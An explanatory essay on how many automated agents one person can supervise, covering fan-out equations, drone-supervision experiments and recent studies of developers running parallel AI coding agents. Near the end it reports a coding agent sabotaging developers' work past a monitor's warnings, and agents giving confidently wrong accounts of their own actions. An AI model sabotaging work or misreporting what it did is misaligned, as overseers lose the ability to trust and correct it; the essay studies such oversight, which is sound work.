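People who multitask well may do better in routine work simply because they can handle more tasks. An employer choosing a supervisor to catch failures also needs to know whether good multitaskers keep a better understanding of what the automation is doing. If they use their spare attention for other tasks, a high score on a multitasking test could be a poor predictor of how they will respond when the automation fails.

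Other research suggests that specific abilities are worth measuring as well as general ability. According to EHS Today, Meike Jipp of the German Aerospace Center had 85 students monitor simulated displays like those of an Airbus A320 while the autopilot and then other systems failed. She found that cognitive lockup was related to working memory and the ability to sustain attention, which an employer could test separately.

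An ability may also matter only when the work is hard enough. Clegg and Wickens (2016), in *The Relationship Between Individual Differences in Switching Performance and Task Engagement*, compared people's ability to switch between tasks with what they then did in those tasks. The two were related only when both tasks had a high workload. An employer who tests candidates on an easy simulation could therefore find no difference between two people who would perform very differently on a busy day.

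## How many automated agents can one person supervise?

Multiple Resource Theory cannot determine how many agents one person can supervise, partly because its scores have no threshold that marks overload and partly because they leave out how often an agent needs help. Suppose that two models of drone need the same help, a new route that the supervisor types while watching a camera image. One model needs it every minute and the other every hour. Typing and watching interfere equally in both cases, so the scores are the same, but the supervisor can look after more drones of the second model.

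Roboticists therefore estimate how long a person can leave an agent alone and how long she must then spend on it. They use these two times to calculate how many agents she can supervise.

### Neglect time and interaction time

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich illustrate neglect time and interaction time with a robot that travels in whatever direction a person sets and stops at the first tree or rock. Its neglect time is how long the person can leave it alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, here a minimum speed towards its goal. Its interaction time is how long the person must then attend to it to restore its performance.

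Neglect time depends on the robot's surroundings and speed as well as its abilities. It is shorter where the trees are denser. Slowing the robot down makes neglect time longer, because the robot takes longer to reach a tree, but it also takes longer to reach its goal. People may also step in before the robot stops, because they see it heading into a dead end or do not trust it. Neglect time measured from actual use will therefore be shorter for a robot that people distrust.

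One cycle of neglect and interaction takes up this share of the person's time:

share of time = interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

If each agent takes a quarter of her time, she can look after four. Fan-out, the estimated number of agents that one person can supervise effectively, is therefore the inverse of the share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

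The number of other agents a supervisor can serve while one runs unattended is neglect time divided by interaction time. Adding 1 for the unattended agent gives the total.

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of a supervisor's attention. The fan-out is 90 ÷ 30 + 1 = 4. The supervisor spends 30 seconds on each of the four drones in turn, and after two minutes the first one needs her again. She has no spare time, so a fifth drone would have to wait.

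Interaction time is hard to measure because nobody can see when a person starts thinking about a particular robot. Olsen and Goodrich suggest estimating it from the fan-out. The researcher gives someone more robots than she can use, counts how many are performing acceptably at regular intervals, and takes the average as the fan-out. If the average is 4 and the neglect time is 90 seconds, the interaction time is 90 ÷ (4 − 1) = 30 seconds. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use a similar method based on how long a robot stays active. This is a reasonable way to compare two interfaces, but it cannot test whether the fan-out equation is correct, because the researcher has to assume the equation to calculate the interaction time.

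#### Interaction time grows with the number of agents

Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into four parts: choosing which robot to help, working out its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as commands. The first two get harder as the number of robots grows, because the person has more robots to search through and has to recall what each was doing. A computer could choose the next robot for her, but she might then need longer to work out why it had chosen that one. Olsen and Goodrich think regaining the context is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

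The interaction time in the equation should therefore be measured with about as many agents as the person can manage. Suppose an interaction takes 30 seconds when the supervisor has one drone, and 5 seconds longer for each drone she adds. With four drones, it takes 45 seconds, and the fan-out is only 90 ÷ 45 + 1 = 3. With three, it takes 40 seconds, and the fan-out is 3.25. She can manage three drones, although the equation gives four if the interaction time is measured with only one.

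### Adding the time that agents spend waiting

The original equation assumes that each agent gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that this is unrealistic. An agent may wait in a queue while the person deals with another one, or it may wait because she has not noticed that it needs her. It also waits during the interaction itself, while she works out what to do, but interaction time already includes that delay. They add only the queue and the unnoticed waiting:

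fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 15 seconds for attention, the fan-out falls from 4 to 90 ÷ (30 + 15) + 1 = 3.

This correction works well when drones wait unnoticed. If the supervisor is idle for 15 seconds before she notices each drone, every interaction takes up 45 seconds of her time. A drone's cycle lasts 90 + 15 + 30 = 135 seconds, which is just long enough for three of these interactions.

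Counting the delay is harder to justify when drones wait in a queue. A supervisor who keeps one drone waiting is busy with another, and the equation already includes that time as the other drone's interaction time. In a 135-second cycle, she could complete four 30-second interactions and have 15 seconds left. The drones would still perform badly while they waited, which is a good reason to count the delay against the system, but the equation then no longer gives the number of drones she has time for.

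Waiting time also depends on the number of agents, so a figure measured with four drones may be wrong for three or six. Cummings and Mitchell intend the equation to set an upper limit and do not claim that it predicts exactly how many vehicles a person can control.

#### Twelve people with four drones each

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four drones that flew themselves. The supervisors changed routes when something unexpected happened, made sure each drone reached its targets on time, and answered questions from a commander in a chat window. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

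The researchers tested four scheduling aids, with three people using each. The simplest was a table of times. The second showed the same information as a coloured timeline. The third added warnings about busy periods ahead and suggested how to avoid them. The fourth had the plain timeline, but the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the supervisor vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

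Drones waited an average of 264 seconds unnoticed, compared with 82 seconds during interactions and 35 in queues. Unnoticed waiting made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Adding the waiting times to the fan-out equation for the harder session cut the predicted number of drones by 36% for supervisors whose computer did the arming and firing, and by up to 67% for those with other aids.

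The aid that gave advice was meant to spread out the supervisor's work, but it unexpectedly added to it. It suggested asking for a later deadline whenever two drones would need attention at the same time, and each change could create a new clash later in the schedule. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell's companion paper on the same experiment, reports that people became fixated on perfecting the whole schedule. In the harder session, people with this aid left drones waiting significantly longer, both in queues and unnoticed, than people whose computer fired the weapons.

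Only three people used each aid, so differences between the aids could easily reflect differences between the people. The measure of unnoticed waiting is also uncertain, because the software could only track mouse clicks and similar actions. It recorded unnoticed waiting whenever a drone needed help and the supervisor was not doing anything else. A supervisor who had seen the problem and was studying the map before acting would probably have looked the same as one who had missed it.

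More importantly, every participant supervised four drones. The experiment shows that waiting can greatly change the predicted fan-out, but it didn't test the new prediction by having people supervise three or six drones.

### Is 70% busy a limit?

In the worked example, a supervisor with four drones is busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell write that people perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time, counting time spent perceiving, thinking and acting. They cite Schmidt's 1978 analysis of air traffic controllers' workload, Rouse's 1983 book on models of people and machines, and Cummings and Guerlain's 2007 study of people supervising missiles.

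Each drone in the example takes up 25% of the supervisor's time, so two take up 50% and three take up 75%. A strict limit of 70% would therefore allow only two drones, half the original estimate.

Queueing theory helps explain why performance would suffer well before a person is busy all the time. If requests arrive at random and vary widely in length, a standard formula gives the average wait:

average wait = average interaction time × share of time busy ÷ share of time free

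With 30-second interactions, the average wait is 30 seconds when the supervisor is busy half the time, 70 seconds at 70% and 270 seconds at 90%. The formula assumes a large number of drones, so it overstates the waits for a few, but those waits also grow as she gets busier. The wait doesn't jump suddenly at 70%. The acceptable wait depends on the work, and a drone that is running out of fuel can't wait as long as one that is photographing a field.

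The 70% figure is the closest thing in this research to a workload limit, but it measures only time. Suppose two supervisors are each busy 60% of the time, one reading maps while people talk to her and the other pressing a button to approve routine requests. Both are under the limit, but Multiple Resource Theory predicts that the first will have much more trouble with an extra task.

A low figure can also result from neglect. If each of three drones waits unnoticed for 15 seconds, its cycle lasts 135 seconds instead of 120, and the supervisor is busy 67% of the time instead of 75%, which meets the limit.

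### What experiments have found

In a review of earlier studies, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared the largest number of vehicles that one person had controlled effectively. They separated steering, navigation (choosing a route and keeping to it) and the mission itself (deciding what to do at the target). The numbers rose with automation:

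| What the person does | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|
| Handles navigation, the mission or both without automated help | 1–2 |
| Gets automated help with both, and usually approves its proposals | 4–5 |
| Leaves navigation to the automation, or can only veto its choices | 8–12 |

The two-vehicle results came from the Illinois drone experiments, which supported one person controlling two drones only with heavy qualifications. The largest number, 12, came from Cummings and Guerlain's missile study. A missile flies fast and does not come back, so a person has little time or fuel to do more than choose its target. The figure of 8 came from simulated munitions that found targets and divided the work among themselves, which real munitions could not yet do. An air traffic control study with 11 aircraft was also in the highest group, but controllers do not manage the missions of the aircraft they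 guide.

The rise from 1 to 12 is therefore partly due to a change in the job. A person supervising 12 missiles makes fewer kinds of decisions about each one than a person supervising two reconnaissance drones. The experimenters also chose how many vehicles to provide. Ruff and others gave people at most four drones, so they could not have found a limit higher than four.

Cummings and colleagues point out further problems. They had to judge the level of automation themselves, from studies not designed for this comparison. Most of the studies relied on experts to say whether a person was performing acceptably, and stricter experts would have arrived at a smaller number of agents. All the experiments used simulators.

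The trend across studies does not always hold within a study. In the experiments by Ruff and others, people with up to four drones did better when they had to approve the automation's proposals than when they could only veto them, though Cummings and Mitchell report that a follow-up found no difference. Supervisors who can only veto a computer's actions may stop checking them, so a system that lets one person supervise more agents can also make that supervision less effective. During the Iraq war, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system could only veto its actions. They had about 15 seconds to veto each one, and their displays were confusing and often wrong. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

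A better method is to decide in advance how much to penalize poor performance. Cummings and colleagues describe a model that added up the cost of fuel, missed targets and delays for armed drones. The model predicted that the total cost would be lowest with two to four drones per person, and that performance would be significantly worse beyond about five.

In *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013) also judge capacity by how much work gets done. They reviewed the literature and designed a model in which each extra vehicle adds less than the one before, until adding another reduces what the whole group achieves. Olsen and Goodrich had expected the benefit of extra robots to level off. If it reverses, a supervisor with too many agents would get more done by leaving some unused.

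### When the assumptions fail

The fan-out equation assumes that the agents work independently, that they need help at a steady rate, and that the supervisor deals with one at a time. Real work can break all three assumptions, which can make the equation overestimate or underestimate how many agents one person can supervise.

#### Agents that depend on each other

Olsen and Goodrich note that robots starting in the same corner get in each other's way, so adding one can shorten the neglect time of the rest. If two drones have to reach a target together, a delay to one also creates work on the other. Coordination can also reduce the operator's work, as it did for the munitions in the review, which needed little supervision because they selected which of them would attack.

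In a swarm, where many simple robots follow local rules, the number of robots may hardly matter to the supervisor. If she can send them all to search a valley with one command, directing 50 takes about as long as directing 20. Hussein and Abbass (2018) report in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* that, in a simulated foraging task, even swarms following naive rules outperformed people who controlled the robots' low-level actions. People were better at adapting to unstructured surroundings, which is a reason to give them the larger decisions rather than control of individual robots.

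#### Demand that comes in bursts

The equation uses averages, but four drones that each need 30 seconds of attention every two minutes will not always need it at different times. If a storm forces all four to change course at once, the supervisor helps the first immediately and the others wait 30, 60 and 90 seconds. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the same number of drones waited significantly longer, both in queues and before the supervisor noticed they needed help, when there were 13 replanning events instead of 7.

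In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme argue that average neglect and interaction times are too crude to predict much of what a vehicle does. They replace the averages with probabilities estimated from moment-by-moment records of people at work, which show each vehicle's state and which vehicle the person is helping. These probabilities describe how a vehicle's state changes with and without help, how long the person takes to move to another vehicle, and which vehicle the person chooses. The researchers then simulate a whole mission by drawing repeatedly from these probabilities.

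The model accurately described how people and vehicles had performed together in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, and it was also used to predict the effect of changing the interface or the vehicles' autonomy. It handles bursts better than the fan-out equation because it accounts for how long the mission has lasted and what all the vehicles are doing. But it needs data from people using a working system or a simulator, whereas a designer can try out the equation with two guessed values. It also still assumes that the vehicles are independent and that the person helps them individually.

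Crandall and colleagues cannot tell whether a person is choosing the next vehicle or monitoring them all, because that would require knowing her intentions. Cummings and Mitchell had the same difficulty identifying when a vehicle was waiting because the operator hadn't noticed that it needed attention.

#### One agent at a time

Cummings and Mitchell justify serving one agent at a time by saying that people can solve only one complex problem at a time. This assumption is close to single-channel theory and is reasonable for replanning two routes. It is less reasonable for simpler work, since some of the Illinois pilots dealt with an alarm on one screen while inspecting a target on the other.

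Even a small overlap between interactions lets the supervisor handle more drones. Suppose she can start listening to the next drone's report 10 seconds before she finishes typing commands for the previous one. She can start an interaction every 20 seconds instead of every 30, so she can serve six drones in a two-minute cycle instead of four. Whether she can do this depends on which resources listening and typing share.

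### Where resource conflict enters the calculation

Multiple Resource Theory can therefore help explain why the times in the fan-out equation vary. If a drone reports a problem by voice while the supervisor is talking on the radio, she may have to ask it to repeat the message. If this adds 10 seconds to the interaction, the fan-out falls from 4 to 90 ÷ 40 + 1 = 3.25. If the drone instead shows a text message while she is studying another drone's camera image, she may be slow to see it, which adds to the time the drone waits unnoticed.

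The theory predicts which of two alerts will cause more delay, but the equation requires the delay in seconds, which has to be measured.

An interface can also be better without letting one person supervise more agents. Illinois pilots with two drones took an average of 10.9 seconds to detect a failure shown on a gauge, but 3.9 seconds when they heard an alarm. With these as the waiting times in the worked example, the fan-out is 3.2 without the alarm and 3.7 with it. The supervisor can manage three drones either way, but she notices problems much sooner with the alarm.

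Adding agents can overload a particular resource even when the supervisor has time for them all. The US Air Force has considered having one pilot supervise several drones on the long flight between their base and the area of operations, when there is little to do. The pilot might have to answer to a separate radio call sign for each drone while ignoring those of drones she had already handed over. Amaddio (2015), in *The Cognition of Multiaircraft Control (MAC)*, tested this in a laboratory. People performed worse with seven call signs than with five when they could confuse the current call signs with earlier ones.

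The participants had no other tasks, so a pilot who also had to navigate might have trouble with fewer call signs. The result probably reflects confusion between similar material as well as a shortage of verbal resources. Whatever the cause, the fan-out equation would not account for the difficulty unless the researcher had measured interaction times with that many call signs in use.

Some queue models can include effects like these. Hussein and Abbass describe one by Donmez and others, in which the supervisor's workload affects how efficiently she handles each task in her queue. A modeller could add resource conflict by making an interaction take longer when it competes with the supervisor's other activities, but would have to estimate the size of that effect from experiments.

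### Rules and staffing in practice

In the United States, companies have needed case-by-case exemptions to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed general rules for such flights in August 2025. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the law gives the agency until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rules, which have been under government review since 10 July.

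The proposal covers operator certification and how drones identify themselves and avoid other aircraft. The FAA reopened it for comment in January 2026 on two subjects, right of way and collision avoidance (Ray, 2026, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*). Neither is directly about the number of drones per pilot, but both could affect it. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some airspace. If a drone that has to give way can avoid the other aircraft by itself, its neglect time hardly changes. If a person has to approve each manoeuvre, every encounter ends the neglect time and adds an interaction. A single limit on drones per pilot would be too strict for the first system or too loose for the second.

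The same times matter for driverless vehicles. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz analysed how long different kinds of intervention took, and how long the operator needed to understand the situation first, to find out whether one person could control several semi-autonomous vehicles. A remote assistant who is not already watching a car has to work out where it is and why it has stopped before she can help.

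Averages can mislead a company about how many cars one assistant can supervise. In an invented example, each car drives for an hour on its own and then needs a minute of the assistant's help, so the fan-out is 60 ÷ 1 + 1 = 61. Keeping her busy no more than 70% of the time reduces this to 42. But if a flooded street stops ten of her cars at once, the last one waits nine minutes. That may be tolerable if the cars have pulled over safely, but not if they are blocking an ambulance.

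The company can shorten the wait without hiring more people per car by letting any free assistant help any car. Suppose it has 200 cars and five assistants. If each assistant has her own 40 cars and the ten stopped cars all belong to one of them, the last car again waits nine minutes. If the assistants share all 200 cars, the last one waits only a minute. The ratio is one to forty in both cases, so we can't tell from a company's ratio of staff to vehicles how many vehicles one person can supervise alone.

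## Does the theory hold for people who supervise AI software agents?

An AI software agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as fixing a fault in an app or filling in a spreadsheet. Its supervisor writes instructions, reads its reports, judges its output and answers its questions. This work involves no steering and nearly all of it is text, so a designer applying Multiple Resource Theory has few idle resources to move the supervisor's work to.

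Researchers have begun to study people who run several AI software agents at once. But experiments that change only the sensory channel (visual or auditory) or the code (verbal or spatial) of the agents' messages seem to be lacking, so most of the theory's predictions for this work are untested.

### From instructions to review

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. Before starting an agent, some developers set limits, for instance by listing things it must never delete. They then planned the task with the agent, often dividing it into small pieces, and reviewed the result afterward. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because small tasks finish quickly.

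The developers talked most about reviewing. They found an agent's code harder to understand than their own. After each correction they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something else.

These interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Coding agents have improved quickly since then, so developers' habits may have changed.

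For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (June 2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents in parallel. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. They typically started another agent to fill the time spent waiting for the first. One developer with five or six agents was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect".

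### Two tasks in the theory's terms

Suppose a supervisor is reviewing a code change from one agent when another agent asks, in writing, what to do about a missing customer record. An analyst could describe the two tasks like this:

| Dimension | Reviewing the code change | Answering the question |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Perception and thought | Perception and thought, then a little typing |
| Code | Verbal | Verbal |
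| Modality | Sight | Sight |
| Visual channel | Focal | Focal |

The review and the question share a level on all four dimensions. If the analyst rates the review as difficult (2) and the question as easy (1), Wickens' simple score is 7 out of 8. Steering a drone while reading messages scored 6, because steering is spatial. The theory therefore predicts strong conflict, but this is an inference from its rules, and nobody seems to have tested it against supervisors' performance.

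A spoken alert should do little to reduce the supervisor's workload. She no longer has to watch for an agent's question, but she still has to read it, look at the relevant code, decide and type. The alert uses hearing instead of sight for only a second or two of a task that may last minutes, and a vibration would help no more.

If the computer read the whole question aloud, the tasks would share only their processing stage and verbal code, and the score would fall to 5. But the supervisor would still be listening to language while reading program code. If she had to look something up before answering, both tasks would need focal vision again, and the score would return to 7. Speaking her answer would not help much either, because reviewing leaves her hands mostly free and speech is also verbal.

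A designer could also change the agents' reports from a verbal code to a spatial one. A coloured map of their progress should interfere less with reading than another paragraph of text. But it would lower the score by only one point, and it would help the supervisor keep track of the agents rather than judge their work.

Analysts could also disagree about the table. Programming code isn't quite ordinary language, so an analyst might class it under Harris and Scott's third code, "symbolic". The score for the written question would then be 6.

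### An agent that speaks

An experiment in *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing spoken reports from AI agents. Thirty people answered arithmetic questions as their main task and filled in a spreadsheet as their second. They worked alone, with an agent that reported in text, or with an agent that reported through the Sidekick system, which adds speech, pictures and colours.

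People did better with Sidekick than when they worked alone or used text, whether the text appeared in a chat or in a small window beside their work. Their spreadsheet work improved, and their arithmetic did not get worse.

However, this result provides little evidence about hearing and sight. The theory predicts that speech helps when it arrives during a competing visual task, but Sidekick used speech, combined with pictures, only when people returned to the agent or watched it work. While they worked on something else, it reported through a small window containing a one-sentence summary, a screenshot and a colour that changed from green to red as the agent's errors accumulated.

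The colours are a closer test of the theory because they show the agent's state without words. But the window also contained text, so the experiment cannot show how much the colours helped.

### Taking turns

Multiple Resource Theory is about tasks that need attention at the same time. A drone operator cannot delay responding to an engine failure, but a coding agent with a question can usually wait until its supervisor finishes reading. The supervisor therefore does much of her work one task at a time, and she loses time by leaving agents waiting and by switching between them.

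The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed described both losses. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, so agents stood idle until somebody looked. This idle time is unnoticed waiting time in the fan-out equation. By the time one developer got back to the first window, they could not remember what they had told the agent there. Olsen and Goodrich had predicted the same problem with robots.

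The theory still applies to part of the job. A supervisor who reads one agent's report while trying to remember her instructions to another may struggle because both tasks need verbal resources. But she would also struggle if she confused the report with the instructions because they were similar. Interviews with developers cannot distinguish between these explanations because all the developers were reading and remembering the same kind of material.

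### A dashboard for coding agents

Long and colleagues also built ParallelPilot, a tool that helps a developer divide work among agents and shows their progress on a dashboard. In August 2026 they tested it with 16 developers, most of whom had little experience of running agents in parallel. Each developer had 20 minutes to complete six programming tasks with ParallelPilot and 20 minutes for six others without it. The researchers varied the order, and developers could run several agents with or without the tool.

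| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

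All the differences were statistically significant except the last two. Developers worked 63% faster and felt they were much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but they did not feel significantly more in control of it.

Tracking became easier even though the dashboard is visual and consists largely of text. ParallelPilot probably helped by removing work, since it identified which tasks depended on each other, summarised the agents' logs and showed their status in one place. Any theory of attention predicts a benefit from this, so the result neither supports nor contradicts the idea of separate resources. The researchers tested the tool as a whole, so they cannot say which part helped.

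The increase from 2.31 to 3.25 agents does not measure how many a person can supervise. ParallelPilot's default plan used three agents, and the programming tasks also limited the number. Two of the six tasks changed the same file, and in another pair, one task depended on the other. Developers could therefore run at most four tasks at once without risking a conflict.

The developers also did not have to review the code, although the theory predicts much of the conflict during review. Asked which condition made the agents' output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it. One said the tool made them less likely to inspect the work deeply. That would fit the lumberjack effect, but the experiment did not measure how well developers understood the code.

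### The "brain fry" survey

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Harvard Business Review*, reported on a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers. "Brain fry" is the article's term for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's capacity. According to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers reported higher productivity when they used up to three AI tools, but much lower productivity with four or more.

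Workers whose use of AI required more oversight, such as reading and interpreting text from a language model, reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. These findings fit the theory, since reading an agent's text competes with the reading that office workers already do. They fit the idea of a single pool of effort equally well, because close oversight is also more work.

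The drop beyond three tools does not show how many agents a person can supervise, because one developer may run eight agents in a single coding tool while a colleague has five tools that she opens once a day. The workers also rated their own productivity, and those already struggling may have turned to more tools, so the tools may not have caused the drop.

According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of workers who used AI had experienced this kind of fatigue, and those who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. ITPro reports shares of 26% in marketing and 18% in software engineering. Software engineers probably run more agents in parallel than marketing staff, so the number of agents is unlikely to fully explain the fatigue.

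### Can one operator track four to six agents?

On a wiki about nuclear operations, the page *Cognitive Load and Agent Supervision Limits* gives a figure of four to six agents per operator in normal conditions, but lists even three as possibly too many when the agents produce a lot of output and the operator also has manual tasks. The page cites Multiple Resource Theory and Cowan's estimate that people can hold about four items in working memory.

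Neither Multiple Resource Theory nor Cowan's estimate that working memory holds four items gives a reason to expect that a supervisor can track six agents. The theory doesn't specify how many agents a person can supervise, and Cowan's estimate gives a limit of four only if each agent takes up exactly one item. A supervisor who has to remember an agent's goal, its progress and her last instruction to it may need three items for that agent alone. If she can read all of this from a screen, she may need none.

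The page cites no experiment for the range either, and its author writes that no published study has measured how performance changes as people supervise more agents built on language models. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed mostly ran two to four agents, but they were doing a different job and chose that number themselves, so it is not a measured limit.

Some programmers have reached similar numbers from experience. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, puts his own limit at three or four agents. He cites Simon Willison, who said he is worn out by 11 in the morning after running four in parallel. Osmani's limit depends on the work, and he expects two agents on unfamiliar design problems to be more tiring than four on well-defined routine changes.

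Time alone could explain Osmani's limit on how many agents he supervises. For a two-hour session with three agents, he chooses tasks whose results he can review in 30 minutes each. If he reviews them within the session, three agents' work takes 90 minutes, or 75% of the session, and a fourth agent's would fill the rest. He would reach the same limit whichever mental resources the reviews required.

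Other people run more agents at once. In *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, an article from the Swedish research institute RISE, director Sverker Janson says he has seven agents' terminals open. His colleague Laurynas Adomaitis replies that this works but makes a very poor interface, because nobody can see what the agents are doing or how they relate to each other. The number of open terminals shows how many agents a person has started, but he may not be supervising all of them well.

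### From single agents to summaries and exceptions

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, said that about 30,000 agents ran at once on its main internal platform. If each person supervised three, that would take 10,000 people. It is unclear from this count how many people were involved or how closely they checked the work, but nobody could supervise that many agents by opening a window for each.

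A supervisor has to start relying on summaries long before that, often with her second or third agent. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of roughly 3,200 words of output per user task and an average adult reading speed of 238 words a minute. At that speed, reading the output of one task takes about 13 minutes, and code is probably slower to read than prose.

Suppose each agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs the supervisor's attention. If she spends 13.4 minutes reading all its output, her fan-out, the number of agents she can supervise, is 20 ÷ 13.4 + 1 ≈ 2.5. If she spends four minutes on a summary and a few spot checks, her fan-out is 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6. An estimate of how many agents one person can supervise is therefore of little use without a description of how thoroughly that person checks their output.

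Developers already take such shortcuts. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often checked the agent's plan instead of its code, accepted code that passed its tests, or skimmed the output. Some asked for a diagram of how data moves through the program, which adds a spatial view to the text. These shortcuts reduce demand, but a plan or summary may not match what the agent did. One developer said that an agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong about 10% of the time but still sounded confident.

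With thousands of agents, people cannot read even the summaries. They have to supervise by exception, with software flagging the agents that need help and a shared team dealing with them. If 1% of 30,000 agents needed help each hour and each case took ten minutes, the 300 cases would create 50 hours of work every hour. Keeping each person busy no more than 70% of the time would require 72 people. Checking every agent, with one person for every six, would require 5,000.

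The right moment to change depends on how much harm a missed error could do, as well as on the number of agents. Adomaitis describes an experiment in which several agents worked for two weeks on a large software product. When every step had to pass full validation, they got stuck in loops, and they finished only after he allowed imperfect code that they could fix later. Allowing imperfect work is sensible when a later check can catch the mistakes, but it is much riskier when an agent can delete a customer database or send money.

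Supervision by exception also fails when the software flags nothing, or when people dismiss what it flags. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers, in which 94% failed to detect that a coding agent had sabotaged their work. When a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% still accepted the malicious code and reported that they had not dwelt on the alerts. A spoken warning might have been harder to ignore, but the developers would still have had to read the code to check whether it was right.
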